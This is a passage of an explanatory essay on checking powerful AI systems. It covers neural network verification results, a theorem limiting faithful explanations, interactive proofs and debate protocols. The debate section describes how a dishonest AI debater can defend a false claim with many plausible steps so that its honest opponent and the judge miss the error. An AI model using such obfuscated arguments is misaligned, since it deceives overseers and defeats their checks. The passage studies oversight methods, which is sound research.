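Melo and colleagues' filter depends on the accuracy of its judge, and nobody has written a judge for harm in general. Whether a chatbot's medical advice harms someone depends on what other medicines that person takes and whether they follow the advice. A proof that the advice is harmless would therefore have to include a model of the patient, and a proof that a superintelligence's actions are harmless would need a model of much of the world.

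Researchers who verify neural networks work on much narrower properties. The most common is local robustness, meaning that small changes to an input, such as slightly brighter pixels in a photograph, never change the network's answer. Even this is hard to check. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Each unit is either on or off, so n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) cites a proof, by reduction from 3-SAT, that verifying the robustness of such networks is NP-complete.

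Verifiers avoid trying every combination by calculating a range for each unit. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, one unit computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ − x₂, and the output is the sum of the two. Both units lie between −2 and 2, so the simplest method gives a range of −4 to 4 for the output. But the output equals 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A better method tracks how each unit depends on the inputs, and here it finds the exact range. If the range is still too wide to prove the property, the verifier can split the problem into two cases, with some unit on in one and off in the other, and repeat. If it doesn't split, or runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

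*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how well thirteen such tools performed. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came a close second.

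The networks were small by current standards. The largest, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers), was the subject of 18 questions, some about changing a single pixel. The overall totals don't show how many of these any tool answered. Two transformers that classify small images had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The team that proposed them had shrunk them to make verification easier. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as either transformer.

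Memory is one obstacle to verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the weights of a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs fill about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores its own calculations. They split the weights across two graphics chips, which reduced the peak memory on each by 34% to 39% for some networks without changing the results. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) reports that existing methods for large language models rely mainly on probing and testing, which can reveal faults but cannot show that there are none.

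Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, and one from the winner. They hope eventually to require a proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

### A limit on explaining AI

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit on complete explanations of a large network, which people might hope for if nobody can verify the network. The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. The text made by repeating 01 a million times has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A typical sequence of a million coin tosses has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the sequence can print it.

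Let x be a question, y an answer and Q(y|x) the probability that the AI system gives that answer. Let E be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the system responds to x. Such an explanation must let a fixed program calculate the probability of every possible answer as precisely as we like. In binary, the theorem states that

−log₂ Q(y|x) + E + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

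Here C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system, the question or the answer. This holds because a program can use the explanation to compress the answer. Once the program can calculate the probabilities, it needs only about −log₂ Q(y|x) more bits to pick out y, and its total length cannot be less than C(y|x).

Suppose the right answer has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the system gives it a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Ignoring the small terms, the explanation needs at least 8,000 bits, or about 1,000 characters. Suzuki and Wang conclude that when a task is complex and the system performs it well, no explanation can be both completely faithful and understandable to people. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and designing AI regulation on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete.

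The theorem uses shortness as a stand-in for being understandable, which is reasonable because nobody can follow an explanation that is too long to read. But the bound is weaker than the conclusion suggests. C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of the answer, because a program can contain the answer, so the inequality never requires an explanation to be much longer than the system's longest answer. A complete explanation of a large language model would probably be far longer than that, but this theorem doesn't prove it. Nobody can compute C(y|x) in general either, so we can't work out the limit for a real task.

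Complexity that comes from pure chance doesn't require a long explanation. A printout of 1,000 coin tosses has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but "each sequence is equally likely" explains it briefly and completely. The theorem also allows useful partial explanations. For example, we can know that the cat detector's output always lies between 0 and 1 without understanding anything else about it.

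### Interactive proofs

Complexity theory also has encouraging results about checking the work of a more powerful machine. For example, a fairly simple program can check a Lean proof of a recent theorem, even if an AI system took weeks to find it. In an interactive proof, the checker also queries the more powerful machine, which lets it verify claims for which nobody knows a short written proof.

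Suppose a powerful machine, the prover, claims that exactly five assignments satisfy both "a or b" and "b or c". A much weaker machine, the verifier, wants to check this without trying all eight. The expression

g(a, b, c) = (a + b − ab)(b + c − bc)

is 1 for every assignment that satisfies both conditions and 0 for the others, so the claim is that its eight values add up to 5. They proceed as follows:

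1. The prover adds up g over all values of b and c, leaves a open, and sends the resulting formula, a + 2. The verifier checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 2 and 3, add up to 5.
2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 4, where the formula gives 6. The prover sends a formula for this case with b left open, 4 + b − 3b². Its values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 2, which add up to 6.
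3. The verifier picks 2 for b, which gives −6. The prover sends 2c − 4, and its values at 0 and 1 are −4 and −2, which add up to −6.
4. The verifier picks 7 for c, which gives 10. It then calculates g(4, 2, 7) itself and also gets 10, so it accepts.

If the prover had claimed six solutions, it would have needed a false formula in the first step, such as 2a + 2. This agrees with the true formula at only one value of a, so the two will almost certainly differ at a randomly chosen value. At a = 4, for example, the false formula gives 10 instead of 6. The prover must then defend another false claim in the next step, and will very likely be caught when the verifier calculates g. If the verifier chooses each number from 1,000 possibilities, a false claim goes undetected at most 0.4% of the time.

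With 100 variables, the verifier needs 100 rounds instead of 2¹⁰⁰ trials. The prover can also show that an instance of 3-SAT has no solution, by proving that the number of solutions is zero. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, extended the method to every problem in PSPACE. The theorem is usually written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems whose yes answers a prover can demonstrate in this way to a polynomial-time verifier that makes random choices. It holds no matter how powerful or dishonest the prover is.

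Gumbau Mezquita argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI system must itself be a general AI system, so each added supervisor would also need auditing. IP = PSPACE shows that a verifier can check individual answers from a more powerful prover. But it does not let the verifier predict what the prover will do next, and it applies only to exact mathematical statements, which "this plan is safe" is not.

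### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a method for questions that people cannot easily put into mathematics. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which made the better case. The researchers hoped that pointing out a lie would be easier than defending one.

"AI Safety via Debate" supports its proposal with an analogy to complexity theory. If a single adviser presents one argument to a polynomial-time judge, the judge can settle problems in NP. If two advisers debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. The two-player version of 3-SAT shows why. To debate whether the first player can force a win, the adviser arguing "yes" plays first in a single game against the adviser arguing "no", and the judge only checks the conditions at the end. The judge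 has to consider only the sequence of choices that the opponent thinks is best, rather than every possible sequence.

The result assumes perfect players and a judge who never gets the last step wrong. Real systems have limited computation, which creates a problem called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can support a false claim with a thousand plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step, so the judge sees no error.

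Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have proposed two protocols for debaters with limited computation. In the first, from 2023, the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation even if its opponent uses exponentially more, as long as the correct reasoning can be written out in a polynomial number of steps. Their 2025 protocol deals with obfuscated arguments. One system breaks a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The first system must then challenge one of the estimates. The second system only has to give estimates that its opponent cannot show to be wrong, and no longer has to find the faulty step.

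The 2025 guarantee holds only if small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. An argument with a thousand independent steps that must all be true does not meet this condition, because if each step is 99.9% likely, the whole argument is about 37% likely. Nobody knows how many important questions have arguments that meet it.

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly without a debate and 88% after one, while weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that AI judges answered more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when judges already had all the information, as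 in mathematics questions, they did not consistently do better with a debate than when answering alone.
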